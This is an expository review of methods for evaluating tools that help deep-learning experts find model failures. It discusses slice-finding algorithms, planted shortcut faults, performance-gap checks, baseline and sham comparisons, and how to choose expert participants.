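# Evaluating tools that help deep-learning experts find model failures: task time, agreement between experts, blinded predictions and interviews

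## Tools that help experts find a model's failures

Diagnostic tools for machine learning are software and methods that help people find and understand the cases in which a trained model fails. Most are for deep learning, where training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers in a many-layered network to fit example data. Nobody can look up the rule that produced a wrong output, because no person wrote it. The tools are intended for experts who build, train or study these models, rather than for lay users or specialists in the field where a model is applied, such as radiologists.

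Without a tool for finding failures, experts have mostly summary figures to work with. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) observed in *iNNspector* that developers often resort to accuracy (the share of test inputs that a model gets right) and loss (the error score that training reduces). These figures don't show what the errors have in common.

*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) is an interview study built around a classifier that sorts photographs of rooms into bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. The researchers arranged its errors so that every living room misclassified as a bedroom contained a sofa that looked like a bed. An expert could not detect this pattern from accuracy alone, as some invented numbers show. If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, its accuracy is 90 per cent. That figure is the same whether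 20 of the 100 errors are living rooms with a bed-like sofa, and the classifier gets every such room wrong, or the errors are all blurred pictures with no object in common. But a classifier with the sofa problem will fail repeatedly in small flats where people sleep on the sofa, and new training photographs might well fix it.

Each photograph in this example is an instance, or one input to the model. "Living rooms with a bed-like sofa" is a slice, a group of instances that share a describable property. A failure case is an instance on which the output is wrong, or right for a reason that will not hold on other data. Measuring accuracy does not reveal the second kind, because those instances count as successes. In the same interview study, one simulated fault was training data in which every living room, and no other kind of room, had a television. A classifier that relies on televisions to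 identify living rooms labels those rooms correctly but mislabels a bedroom that has a television.

Slices of this sort also occur in real models. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained a car detector whose detections were right about 80 per cent of the time overall, but 12 per cent of the time in a slice full of motorcycles.

### Kinds of tool

Heatmaps colour the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Two standard methods, saliency maps and GradCAM, use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel or an internal value changed slightly. A heatmap of the sofa photograph might highlight the sofa, but this is only a hint from one picture. Spinner and colleagues also collect many criticisms of such explanations: they can be fragile, misleading and easy to manipulate, and they give little guidance on what to change in the model's architecture.

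Slice-finding algorithms analyze a model's errors together. They convert each picture the model got wrong into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar pictures lie close together, and then search for dense clusters. Yan and colleagues add a language model that writes an explanation of each cluster.

Interactive error browsers leave more of the search to the expert. *VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which an engineer can type a phrase such as "people wearing hats", retrieve matching images even though nobody has labelled the data for hats, and compare the model's performance on those images with its performance on the whole dataset. Many recent tools are hybrids. The one from Yan and colleagues, for example, is both a slice-finder and a browser.

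Feature viewers show experts what is happening inside a language model. They rely on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as mathematics or misspelt words. Neuronpedia, a public site, has a dashboard for each feature with a written explanation and the snippets of text that activate it. A typical autoencoder has 16,384 features or more, far too many for people to read, so researchers use language models to write the explanations and to grade them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that this process has no outside standard of correctness. A low grade may mean that the feature responds to a jumble of unrelated text, or that the explaining model missed a real pattern. Their tool helps interpretability researchers tell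 these two cases apart. However, a bad explanation of a feature does not by itself show that the language model fails on any instance.

### From a surfaced instance to an action

All these tools support the same process. The tool shows the expert some instances out of thousands. The expert picks those that look like real failures, forms a belief about their cause, and acts on it by collecting data, correcting labels, changing the model or holding back its release.

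Researchers have described the chain in slightly different ways. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarises a framework by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people collect instances and outputs, group them, form hypotheses and then assess those hypotheses. Yuan and colleagues interviewed seven machine-learning engineers about their routine and found a similar order. The engineers checked overall metrics, looked at the samples with poor results, suspected a cause, and then changed the model, the data or the metric. The assessment step in Cabrera's framework belongs between suspecting a cause and making a change, but people tend to skip it.

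Experts can succeed at a late step in debugging without succeeding at the earlier ones. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight researchers and engineers two debugging tasks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The participants could turn the model's internal components up or down and watch the prediction change. Labarta and colleagues scored separately whether each participant recognised the fault, named the component responsible, and corrected the output. In the first task, words visible in a picture overrode what the picture showed. Seven participants recognised this, six named the component, and all eight corrected the output. One participant corrected it on the fourth attempt without having recognised the fault or named the component. Counting only corrections would not have distinguished this participant from the rest. Labarta and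 colleagues acknowledge that the faults were easy to see. Correcting an output also meant changing the prediction for only one picture, and three participants said this didn't guarantee that the change would work for others.

A tool can also find real failures but explain them wrongly. In Yan and colleagues' system, a language model attributed one slice of a dog detector's errors to the detector mistaking towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. The researchers thought it more likely that the detector had drawn its box around only part of the dog, or that towels and pillows had hidden the rest. An expert who trusted the language model's explanation would have collected the wrong pictures.

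Four measures can show what a tool does to this chain, and they take their readings at different links:

- **Time** runs from the first surfaced instance to the pick, or on to a stated cause if the researchers let the clock run that far.
- **Agreement** takes its reading at the pick: do two experts with the same photographs in front of them choose the same ones?
- **Blinded prediction** tests the belief. The expert states what the model will do on a fresh instance before seeing its output. Someone who blames bed-like sofas should predict "bedroom" for a new living room that has one, and the model's output then bears the prediction out or refutes it.
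- **Interviews** cover the belief and the intended action, in the expert's own account. They can also bring out why an expert picked one instance and passed over another.

None of the four shows whether the action works. Testing that requires carrying out the action, which Yan and colleagues did in one case. They took eight slices that experts had saved for a person detector, gathered similar training images, and trained the detector for another round. Its mean average precision, a standard overall score for detectors, rose from 0.754 to between 0.78 and 0.79. Another round on the original training data lowered the score to about 0.73, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

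### How practitioners searched in 2023

A few years ago, Balayn and colleagues studied how experts did this work, mostly without such tools, by interviewing 18 practitioners for about an hour each. All had at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. Four had little experience with computer vision, seven a moderate amount and seven more than that. In the scenario they were all given, an intern had trained the room classifier on photographs from the web for a company that wanted to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. The intern had left, and the practitioner had to decide whether the model was ready for use or what to improve. Each practitioner received the test accuracy, a few example photographs with the model's answers, and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gave each label to each true class.

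The researchers had chosen the photographs to simulate several faults. They also hinted at a larger one, which was that the training pictures were glossy and professional, while users would take ordinary snapshots at home.

Practitioners who looked for visible errors began with the confusion matrix. Most looked first at the classes with the most errors, though two experienced participants preferred the rarest ones, which they considered more informative. Few worried about failures that the matrix could not show. Only two highly experienced participants mentioned the model's robustness to natural changes in the pictures, such as dimmer light. Three quarters of participants with moderate or high experience discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them.

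Participants readily formed beliefs about the causes of failures. One looked at an unusual bed and supposed that the dataset needed more unusual beds. But only three of the 18 participants described a direct test of such a belief. One of the three would mask everything in a kitchen picture except its white areas and check whether the model's probability for "kitchen" went up. More commonly, participants would make a correction and see whether the model improved. This is slower because it often requires retraining. It also gives weaker evidence about the cause, because new training pictures differ from the old ones in many ways besides the beds.

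Practitioners hardly used any research tools except saliency maps, and one stopped consulting even those once accuracy was high enough. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to lack of awareness. That is probably not the only reason, because when they showed experienced participants unfamiliar explanation methods, only half could think of a use for them.

Participants in this study described what they would do with a hypothetical model, without code or a running system to work on, and the study covered only image models before deployment. Tools have changed a good deal since, but engineers still seem to act on causes they haven't tested. The seven whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed for their 2025 paper also seldom validated a suspected cause before changing something. One of them had spent one to two hours picking out images with particular facial features by hand. Yuan and colleagues were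 designing a tool to fill this gap, which is a reason for some caution, but two teams heard of the same habit in separate interviews. A tool that only speeds up finding suspicious instances would not change that habit.

### The usual study

Most published tests of new tools are short and undemanding. The test by Yan and colleagues is typical, though more careful than some. Six machine-learning practitioners in driver assistance, none of whom were co-authors or familiar with the system, had a ten-minute tutorial. They then explored the tool for thirty minutes while thinking aloud, filled in a questionnaire and gave comments.

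*RAGExplorer* (2026) is a tool for comparing systems that let a language model look up documents before it answers. In its evaluation, four experts went through much the same routine: a 15-minute introduction with a live demonstration, free exploration, then 20 minutes of questionnaire and interview. Two of the four had advised the developers during the tool's design. Evaluators of interactive analysis tools commonly interview users after a period of use, according to *Complex Cognition* (2026), a work on how to evaluate such tools.

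These tools tend to score well on questionnaires. Participants in the study of *ConceptViz* (2025), a viewer of language-model features, rated its workflow 4.67 and its ease of use 4.58 on average. Such ratings matter because experts will not adopt a tool that they find confusing, but they are weak evidence that anyone found a real failure, or found it sooner than with an ordinary folder of images. The study of *CLEAR* (2025), an error-analysis tool for language models, addressed speed more directly by asking its 12 participants, only one of whom was a model developer, whether the tool saved them time. Their answers are impressions, which timing the tasks could have confirmed or corrected.

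The rest of the evidence comes from what experts discover during free use, and it also needs checking. One expert in the study by Yan and colleagues suspected that snow caused the car detector to make mistakes, so they searched for snow scenes and assembled a slice with five false alarms and eight missed cars. The tool computed a precision of 0.38 and a recall (the share of real cars detected) of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. The expert concluded that snow cover, branches and poor visibility can hurt the detector. That is quite plausible, but a slice built this way will tend to look bad whatever the weather, because the search retrieves only errors, and correct detections join the slice only if they lie close to those errors. The 12 per cent figure for motorcycles depends on the same way of counting correct detections.

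## Setting the task and deciding what counts as a real failure

To test whether a diagnostic tool is useful, researchers first need to say what experts should do better with it than without it. Usually this means finding failures faster, finding more of them, finding the right ones, or repairing the model better. A tool can help with some of these but not others. For example, a tool that lists every blurred photograph in a test set might help experts find many failures quickly without helping them understand why the model confuses living rooms with bedrooms.

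### Matching the claim to a task

| Claim: experts will... | Task | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| find failures faster | Find a set number of failures | Minutes until the last correct find |
| find more failures | Search freely for a set time | Number of different correct finds |
| find the right ones | Make a set number of picks, or describe a slice in words | Share of picks or descriptions that an independent check confirms |
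| repair the model better | Use the findings to retrain or correct the model | Accuracy on new images of the same kind, and on other images |

The limits on time and picks matter. Without a cap on picks, an expert could find every failure by picking every image in the test set. A cap prevents this, but it also means the study cannot measure how many failures an expert would eventually have found.

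In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether their tool, AdaVision, helps experts find more model failures. AdaVision searches five billion web images for pictures that match a typed phrase. The user marks whether the model handled each picture correctly, and the tool then looks for pictures similar to the failures. All 40 participants had taken at least a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Each worked for two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a version that searched by phrase alone. They found nearly twice as many failing images with the full tool.

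Ten pictures of stop signs half covered in snow add ten to that count, even though they reveal only one fault. The researchers told participants to move on after eight to ten failures of one kind, and they also counted the kinds. With the full tool, 12 of the 40 participants found two or more distinct faults, compared with one of the 40 with the plain version. The number of distinct faults is more informative for someone who has to fix the model.

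Gao and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier by training it a little further on 600 images from 30 of the failing groups. Its accuracy on new images from the same groups rose from 72.6 to 91.2 per cent. However, training it further on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects instead raised accuracy to 82.5 per cent, so just over half of the gain didn't depend on having found the failures. Accuracy did not fall on control images chosen to reveal side effects. For example, the classifier had been labelling lemons next to tea as consommé, so the researchers tested it on real consommé. These results support the claim that the groups were worth finding. To show that experts repair models better with the tool, the researchers would also have had to retrain the model on what participants found with the plain version.

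### The performance gap

A single pick is correct if an independent check confirms that the model fails on that image. A description such as "stop signs in snow" is harder to judge, because the model will get some of those images right. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, treat such a description as a hypothesis that the model does worse on the group, and they judge it by the performance gap:

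performance gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the described group

Suppose a detector finds 70 per cent of all stop signs but only 33 per cent of those in snow, a gap of 37 percentage points. The hypothesis that the detector does worse on stop signs in snow counts as correct if the gap is larger than a threshold, which Johnson and colleagues set at 20 percentage points.

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before they see the results and report what happens at others. The gap also doesn't reflect how common the group is, so a study that reports only gaps will favour rare, dramatic failures over common, moderate ones. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, describe a classifier that missed 31 per cent of all purses and 42 per cent of those without a prominent buckle. The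 gap of 0.11 would make the hypothesis about buckles incorrect at a threshold of 0.2, but 64 per cent of all the missed purses were in this group. Singla and colleagues call the share of all errors that fall in a group its error coverage.

*GH-ESD* (2025), a more recent slice-finding method, replaces the single cut-off with a trend. A group counts as a systematic failure if errors become more frequent as images fit the group's description more strongly. For example, a model would miss more stop signs in deep snow than in a light dusting. This test suits properties that vary by degree, but it would be of little use for a property that is either present or absent.

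### Four standards of correctness

Both single picks and gaps depend on knowing which outputs are really wrong. The easiest standard to use is the list of errors already recorded for a labelled test set, but the set's labels can be too narrow. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, gives one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so a model that correctly names another of those objects is marked wrong. For this reason, Gao and colleagues had their participants accept any object in the picture as a correct answer.

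A worse problem is circularity, which also affected the snow slice in the study by Yan and colleagues. It arises because many tools select images from the same list of errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, a 2024 paper on slicing data by meaning, explains that a model that does badly on a slice chosen this way often does no worse than usual on the complete set of images that fit the concept. Slices can also have high error rates by chance, and anyone who looks through 1,000 slices of a model with no systematic fault will find some. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes an audit method for language models that uses decoys to guard against such chance findings. The method recovered strong associations in controlled tests and reported none on two public benchmarks.

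Planted faults avoid the circularity because the researchers know the answer in advance. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To check that the classifier had learned the fault, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, and it gave the label that went with the background 97 per cent of the time. This check is essential because a model may not learn a planted pattern, and in that case experts who don't find the fault have made no mistake.

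In the same paper, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at dog pictures with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on a planted shortcut. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the faulty model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. A rating of 2 shows that a participant doubted the model, but researchers have to ask for the cause to learn whether the participant found the shortcut.

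Planting a fault takes some work, since someone has to build the data and train the model, but scoring is then easy. The main weakness is that planted faults tend to be cleaner than natural ones, and developers may choose a kind that their tool happens to display well. The instructions can also reveal too much. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that earlier tests had assumed people knew which shortcut to look for, whereas identifying it is the harder task. An expert told to check the backgrounds is no longer diagnosing the model. Audits in which teams search a model for a hidden fault follow the same principle.

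A third standard, for hypotheses stated in words, is to gather new images that match the expert's description and measure the model's accuracy on them. Gao and colleagues did this with 50 new images per description. A strong classifier failed on 28 per cent of the images that matched groups found with AdaVision. When the slice-finding algorithm Domino had found the groups and a language or captioning model had described them, the classifier failed on only 7 to 9 per cent, no worse than its failure rate on ImageNet. One of these machine-written descriptions, of a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, made sense, but the classifier failed on just 10 per cent of the new images that matched it.

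The comparison somewhat favours AdaVision, because its users had searched the same web collection that supplied the new images, while Domino had only ImageNet. Testing on new data also takes a lot of work, since someone has to find and inspect dozens of images for every hypothesis. The search method can also affect whether a hypothesis is confirmed.

The last standard is a reference set labelled by blinded assessors, who decide what each image shows without knowing the model's output or which images the tool singled out. Blinding matters most for the doubtful cases. An assessor who knows that the model's output was "bedroom" may see a sofa bed in the image and accept that answer. The workload is manageable for a small study. Two assessors who spend 15 seconds on each of 400 images need 100 minutes apiece, plus time to settle their disagreements. Assessors can establish that an output is wrong,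 but they can't tell from a picture why it is wrong, or whether a correct output relied on a shortcut. To find that out, researchers have to change something, such as the image's background, and run the model again.

### Checking people's hypotheses

Earlier human tests of slice-finding algorithms mostly measured only whether people could describe the groups of errors the algorithms found. Singla and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft an hour each to examine two groups of errors. All of them could describe at least one group, and ten could describe both. They also suggested many remedies, most often collecting more data. Johnson and colleagues note that nobody checked whether the descriptions were correct, and they designed their own experiment to do so.

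The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot, both slice-finding algorithms, each produced four slices per object. The main difference between them is that Domino measures the similarity of images with CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, whereas PlaneSpot uses the internal activity of the model under study. As a baseline, the researchers also drew four random groups per object from the photographs in which the model had missed that object. This made 60 slices, 20 from each source.

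All 15 participants were computer-science students who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or computer vision, or had practical experience in the field. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. For every slice, they looked at 20 photographs, wrote down one group on which they thought the model did worse, marked the photographs that belonged to that group, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three participants saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

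The wording of this task came from a pilot study. When participants could write anything, they often combined two groups in one answer, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes next to a striped animal, and it's unclear what to measure when checking such an answer. The final instructions asked for a single concept that another person could apply to a new picture. "Small tennis rackets" was an example of a bad answer, and "tennis rackets designed for children" was a better one.

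To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and, following a written guide, kept up to 40 that matched. They didn't know which source the slice had come from or how the model had performed on the photographs. They then compared the model's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on the 100 that CLIP ranked as most typical of the object. They dropped 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, which left 136.

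Of these, 51 per cent were correct. The table breaks this down by source and gives the results of two other ways of checking.

| Source of the slice | Main check | Comparison with all photographs of the object | Different search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the sources were equal. It is probably too low here because the test treated all the hypotheses as independent, although each participant wrote up to 12 of them and three people described each slice. Still, Domino beat random errors in all three versions of the check and at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. PlaneSpot's advantage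 over random errors was significant at only one of the seven thresholds the researchers tried.

People who looked at a random handful of errors were right about a third of the time, so the 73 per cent for Domino is roughly double the baseline. Without that baseline condition, all of the 73 per cent would have been attributed to the algorithm.

The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how the researchers checked them. The model recognised broccoli in 88 per cent of the 100 most typical photographs but in only 58 per cent of all photographs of broccoli. Suppose it had recognised 60 per cent of those that matched a participant's description. The gap would be 0.28 by the first comparison, which would make the hypothesis correct, but −0.02 by the second, which would not. The share also depends on how the researchers searched for matching photographs. In a small trial with five hypotheses,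 the model was right on 47 per cent of the matching photographs found by one method and 30 per cent of those found by the other. The three sources ranked in the same order every time, so the study is much better evidence for the ranking than for any single percentage.

Many individual verdicts are also uncertain because they rest on few photographs. If a model is right about half the time, its measured accuracy on 15 photographs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is large compared with a 20-point threshold. The 44 discarded hypotheses were those with few matching photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare situations, which are often the ones that worry safety engineers.

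The most useful finding for people who design such studies is that a slice's coherence, or how well its photographs fit a single description, had almost no relation to the size of the performance gap. The rank correlation between the number of fitting photographs and the gap was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was not significant. Participants found the two algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random ones, and on average about 13 of the 20 photographs fitted their description, against 9 for random errors. But even when at least 15 fitted, only 60 per cent of hypotheses were correct, about the same as for the two algorithms' slices in general.

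Johnson and colleagues argue convincingly that this happens because the algorithms are designed to return errors. If a model recognises most giraffes that stand near zebras, an algorithm can still gather the few the model misses into one tidy slice, and anyone who looks at the slice will conclude that zebras are the problem. So a tool's developers still have to check the hypotheses, even when the slices are neat and participants find them easy to describe.

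Participants also often interpreted the same slice differently. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the 40 slices the algorithms produced.

It's unclear how far these results apply to working experts, because the participants were students who had never worked with this model or its data. Professionals might recognise a misleading slice sooner, or they might be more attached to their first idea. The students also couldn't look beyond the 20 photographs, and several said they would have liked to search for others to test their description. Interactive tools such as AdaVision allow this, so the results apply mainly to tools that present a fixed set of images.

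### Later tests

Later human tests have mostly measured something easier than correctness. In the evaluation of *VLSlice* (2023), an interactive slice-finding tool, 22 participants, each assigned to one condition, looked for as many slices as possible among pictures related to phrases such as "a photo of a CEO". Those with the tool collected more images in more coherent slices, but coherence did not predict correctness in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues. In the study of *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners used the method and its predecessor to find slices of a bear classifier's errors, then said which they preferred on four criteria, including practical value for debugging. All four preferred the new method on every criterion.

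*Divisi* (2025), a tool for searching data for subgroups, was evaluated in a think-aloud study of how data scientists might use it. The questionnaire for *CLEAR* also asked people to compare the tool with their current way of working. Neither method would show whether a participant had left with a wrong idea about the model.

### How many images to show

The number of images shown to participants is part of the task. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) present a tool that groups the images on which a network fails, so that safety engineers can inspect a few from each group. They tested how few are enough with 19 PhD students rather than engineers. Each student answered three questions, one with 5 images, one with 10 and one with 15. The images in each question came from a different group, and the student ticked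 what they had in common from a list. The images showed computer-generated eyes and faces, so the researchers could look up the exact gaze direction or head position in the simulator's settings.

With 5 images, 89 per cent of the answers were correct, with 10 images 84 per cent, and with 15 images 74 per cent. For 19 people, that is 17, 16 and 14 correct answers. The differences were not significant and could easily be chance. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that a larger set is harder to take in and more likely to include images that don't belong, and they conclude that five are enough. Using five images is a sensible working rule for their tool, but the experiment is too small to rule out that more images help with other material.

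These percentages are much higher than those of Johnson and colleagues, but the task was easier because participants ticked an answer on a list instead of putting a hypothesis into words. The standard of correctness also differed. An answer was correct if it matched a simulator setting that the images shared and that the researchers considered a likely cause of errors, such as a gaze direction on the border between two labels. Participants could therefore score well by seeing what the images had in common. Nobody tested whether the network did worse on new images with the same property.

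### An imagined study

Suppose researchers want to test a tool that highlights suspicious images. They train a classifier to recognise animals and plant two background shortcuts in its training data by showing nearly all the camels on sand and nearly all the ducks on water. The classifier therefore tends to label images with sand "camel" and images with water "duck".

The researchers then put together two pools of 200 images. Each pool contains 30 real failures, caused by sand in one pool and by water in the other. An image counts as a real failure if the classifier's answer changes when the researchers replace only the background. This includes camels that the classifier recognises only because of the sand, so experts can't find all the failures by looking for wrong labels. Some other images have wrong labels for unrelated reasons, such as blur, and do not count. The researchers match the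 pools for difficulty as well as they can. They use a different shortcut in each so that an expert who works out the first can't look for it again in the second.

Twelve experts have 20 minutes per pool to pick the 10 images on which they trust the classifier's answer least and to write one sentence about the cause. Nobody mentions backgrounds to them. They see every image with the classifier's answer. When they have the tool, it also highlights 15 of the 200 images, 5 of which are real failures.

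The main outcome is how many of the 10 picks are correct, so the study tests whether experts find the right failures. Task time adds some evidence on speed. The study can't show whether experts find more failures, because even 10 correct picks would cover only 10 of the 30, and it doesn't test repair.

Before anyone takes part, the researchers can work out what guessing would achieve:

- An expert who picks at random from the whole pool is right 30/200 = 15 per cent of the time, or 1.5 times in 10 picks.
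- An expert who picks at random among the highlighted images is right 5/15 = 33 per cent of the time, or 3.3 times in 10 picks.

Someone who trusts the tool without using their own judgement would therefore do more than twice as well as someone who guesses without it. Four correct finds would be impressive from an expert without the tool, because picking at random from the pool has a less than 5 per cent chance of producing four or more. They would be less impressive with it, because picking at random from the highlights has a 43 per cent chance.

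The highlighted images include only five real failures, so an expert has to look elsewhere in the pool to find more. Of the remaining 185 images, 25 are real failures, so a random pick is right about 14 per cent of the time. An expert who has understood from the highlighted images that sand is the problem should do far better. The researchers should therefore record whether each pick was highlighted, and score highlighted and unhighlighted picks separately.

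## Choosing the experts, the comparison and the order of work

The 12 experts in the imagined study represent everyone who might use the tool, so they should already do the work it supports. For a tool that helps debug image classifiers, the experts should be people who train such classifiers and investigate their mistakes. A programmer who has only used finished models through someone else's software doesn't qualify.

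The easiest way to screen candidates is to ask about their experience. Song, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *DEEPLENS*, when they tested a tool that helps developers find texts unlike a language model's training data. They recruited 24 people through university mailing lists. Eleven reported one year of experience with machine learning, 12 reported two to five years and one reported more. Twenty were master's or doctoral students, three were professional developers and one was a data scientist. Years of experience are a rough guide at best, because a second-year doctoral student may have investigated many more errors than someone who has run the same training script for five years.

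A ten-minute practical test gives the researchers better information about a candidate's skill. They might describe a classifier that is right on 95 per cent of a test set in which 95 per cent of the photographs show cats, and ask what the candidate would want to know next. A competent candidate will point out that a model that always answers "cat" would score just as well. The researchers might then show ten misclassified photographs and ask for a possible cause and a way to check it. The errors in these photographs shouldn't involve backgrounds, because that would reveal the fault that the experts are supposed to discover.

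If the pass mark required candidates to describe a direct test of a suspected cause, it would exclude most of the people who do this job. Only three of the 18 experienced practitioners whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed described one. It is better to exclude only candidates who can't interpret the results at all, and to use the others' scores to spread stronger and weaker candidates evenly across the groups.

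### Who takes part in published studies

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviewed 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning. In 40 of them, researchers consulted experts about what the tool should do. Many gave no reason for choosing those experts, and very few described their procedure well enough for anyone to repeat it. In three papers, the authors themselves were the expert participants. Only eight papers measured how well people performed with the tool. All 52 relied at least partly on case studies, in which a real or hypothetical user explores data and arrives at an insight.

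*State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent review of systems that combine language models with charts, maps and other visual displays. It found that 25 of 48 papers reported an evaluation with outside participants. The median number of participants was 12, and 8 of the 25 evaluations included expert users. Ten measured accuracy or a similar score, and seven measured completion time. The systems' uses range from surgery to football commentary, so the experts may well be surgeons rather than deep-learning specialists. A 2013 survey of visualization research found a median of nine participants, so small studies seem to have been normal across the field for a long time. With 12 people, researchers can expect to detect only large differences.

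### Why a tool's designers should not be its test subjects

Subramonyam and Hullman also noticed that in several papers the same few experts helped design the tool and then evaluated it. The developers of CNNVis, a viewer for image-recognition networks, for example, met six deep-learning experts regularly over twelve months and made three of them co-authors.

Experts who helped develop the tool are valuable advisers but poor test subjects. They have had months to learn an interface that other users will be seeing for the first time. The developers have also shaped the tool around these experts' habits, and often around data they know well, so their success shows mainly that the tool suits them. Those who are co-authors want the tool to do well, which is a stronger motive than an ordinary participant's wish to please. If the study uses a planted fault, they may also know what it is.

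Developers of slice-finding algorithms have often done the whole evaluation themselves. According to Johnson and colleagues, the developers of several algorithms looked at the top three, five or ten images in each slice and described what they had in common. One team argued that its method was better than a competitor's because the images in each of the competitor's slices seemed to have little in common. The team may have been right, but people who know which slices are their own can hardly judge this impartially.

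Collaborators can still help by trying out the study before it starts. They will notice confusing instructions and broken buttons, and the researchers can leave the collaborators' results out of the analysis. The researchers should ask all other participants whether they have seen the tool before and report the answers.

### What to compare the tool with

A case study can show that a tool helped someone once. Subramonyam and Hullman argue that showing it helps on average requires more cases and a baseline that represents what experts would do without the tool. Researchers can choose from several baselines, each suited to a different question.

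| Baseline condition | What a difference in results reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's usual tool | Everything that would change if the expert switched | Experts use different tools, and know their own far better than the new one |
| A spreadsheet of instances, labels and outputs | The whole tool, compared with plain access to the same data | Easy to beat if experts normally use something better |
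| An earlier version of the tool | The changes since that version | Neither version may be of any use |
| The tool with a view removed | The contribution of that view | The reduced version may be clumsier than anything experts would choose |
| A random sample of errors | The way the tool selects and groups instances | No information about the rest of the interface |
| A sham version that highlights instances at random | The information in the highlights | Requires deception, and experts may see through it |

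The expert's usual tool is the most relevant baseline for a company deciding whether to adopt a new one. However, developers can't learn from a good result which part of the new tool to keep, and a bad result may only mean that the experts needed more practice with it. An earlier version of the same tool is a convenient baseline but much less informative. The four practitioners in the study of *HiBug2* compared it only with its predecessor, so their unanimous preference isn't evidence that either version is better than an ordinary folder of misclassified images.

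Song and colleagues made their baseline by removing two views from their tool, DeepLens. The cluster view groups similar texts and displays each group's most frequent words, and the highlighting view marks the important words in a single text. Without these views, participants could still sort, filter and search a list of the unusual texts. Each participant used both versions, on different data, and had 20 minutes per version to find as many types of unusual text as possible. For example, one model had learned to sort encyclopedia entries into four categories, such as companies and artists, and the new data contained ten more.

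Participants found an average of 3.54 correct types with the full tool and 1.25 with the reduced one. In the encyclopedia task, the averages were 7 and 2.3 out of 10. Participants also gave fewer incorrect types with the full tool, an average of 0.52 compared with 1.64, so they weren't simply guessing more often.

The difference is large, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the contributions of the two views because they removed both at once. The cluster view probably accounts for most of the difference, since 23 of the 24 participants relied on it heavily, whereas those with the reduced version had to inspect texts one by one, which one participant called tedious. To check this, the researchers would need to test two more versions, each with only one of the views. They also judged the answers themselves, and they don't mention hiding which version each answer came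 from. The model also doesn't necessarily fail on texts unlike its training data, so the experiment measured how well people describe unfamiliar data, not how well they find failures.

A random sample of errors makes a narrower comparison. Johnson and colleagues chose it to imitate a practitioner who looks through misclassified images in no particular order. Participants saw 20 photographs at a time in every condition, so the interface could not explain why their hypotheses were more often correct with Domino's slices. They call this comparison a sanity check. An algorithm that does no better than a random sample isn't worth running, but one that does better may still be less useful than a good search tool.

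### The sham version

Highlights can help experts simply because the experts believe in them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster when they believed an AI system was assisting them. The system was fake, and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. Similarly, an expert who thinks software has already found the suspicious images may search with more confidence and give up less easily.

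A sham version controls for this effect. In the imagined study, it would look exactly like the tool but highlight 15 of the 200 images at random. On average, 2.25 of these would be real failures instead of 5, so picking at random from the highlights would be no better than from the whole pool. If experts did equally well with both versions, the choice of images to highlight would have made no difference, even if both beat a plain image browser. About one random set in 20 will contain five or more real failures, so the researchers should draw a new set for each expert.

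Few researchers compare a sham with a working system, which is the comparison that a tool's developers need. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) identifies only four user studies that did this, and 11 that compared a sham with a baseline to test for a placebo effect.

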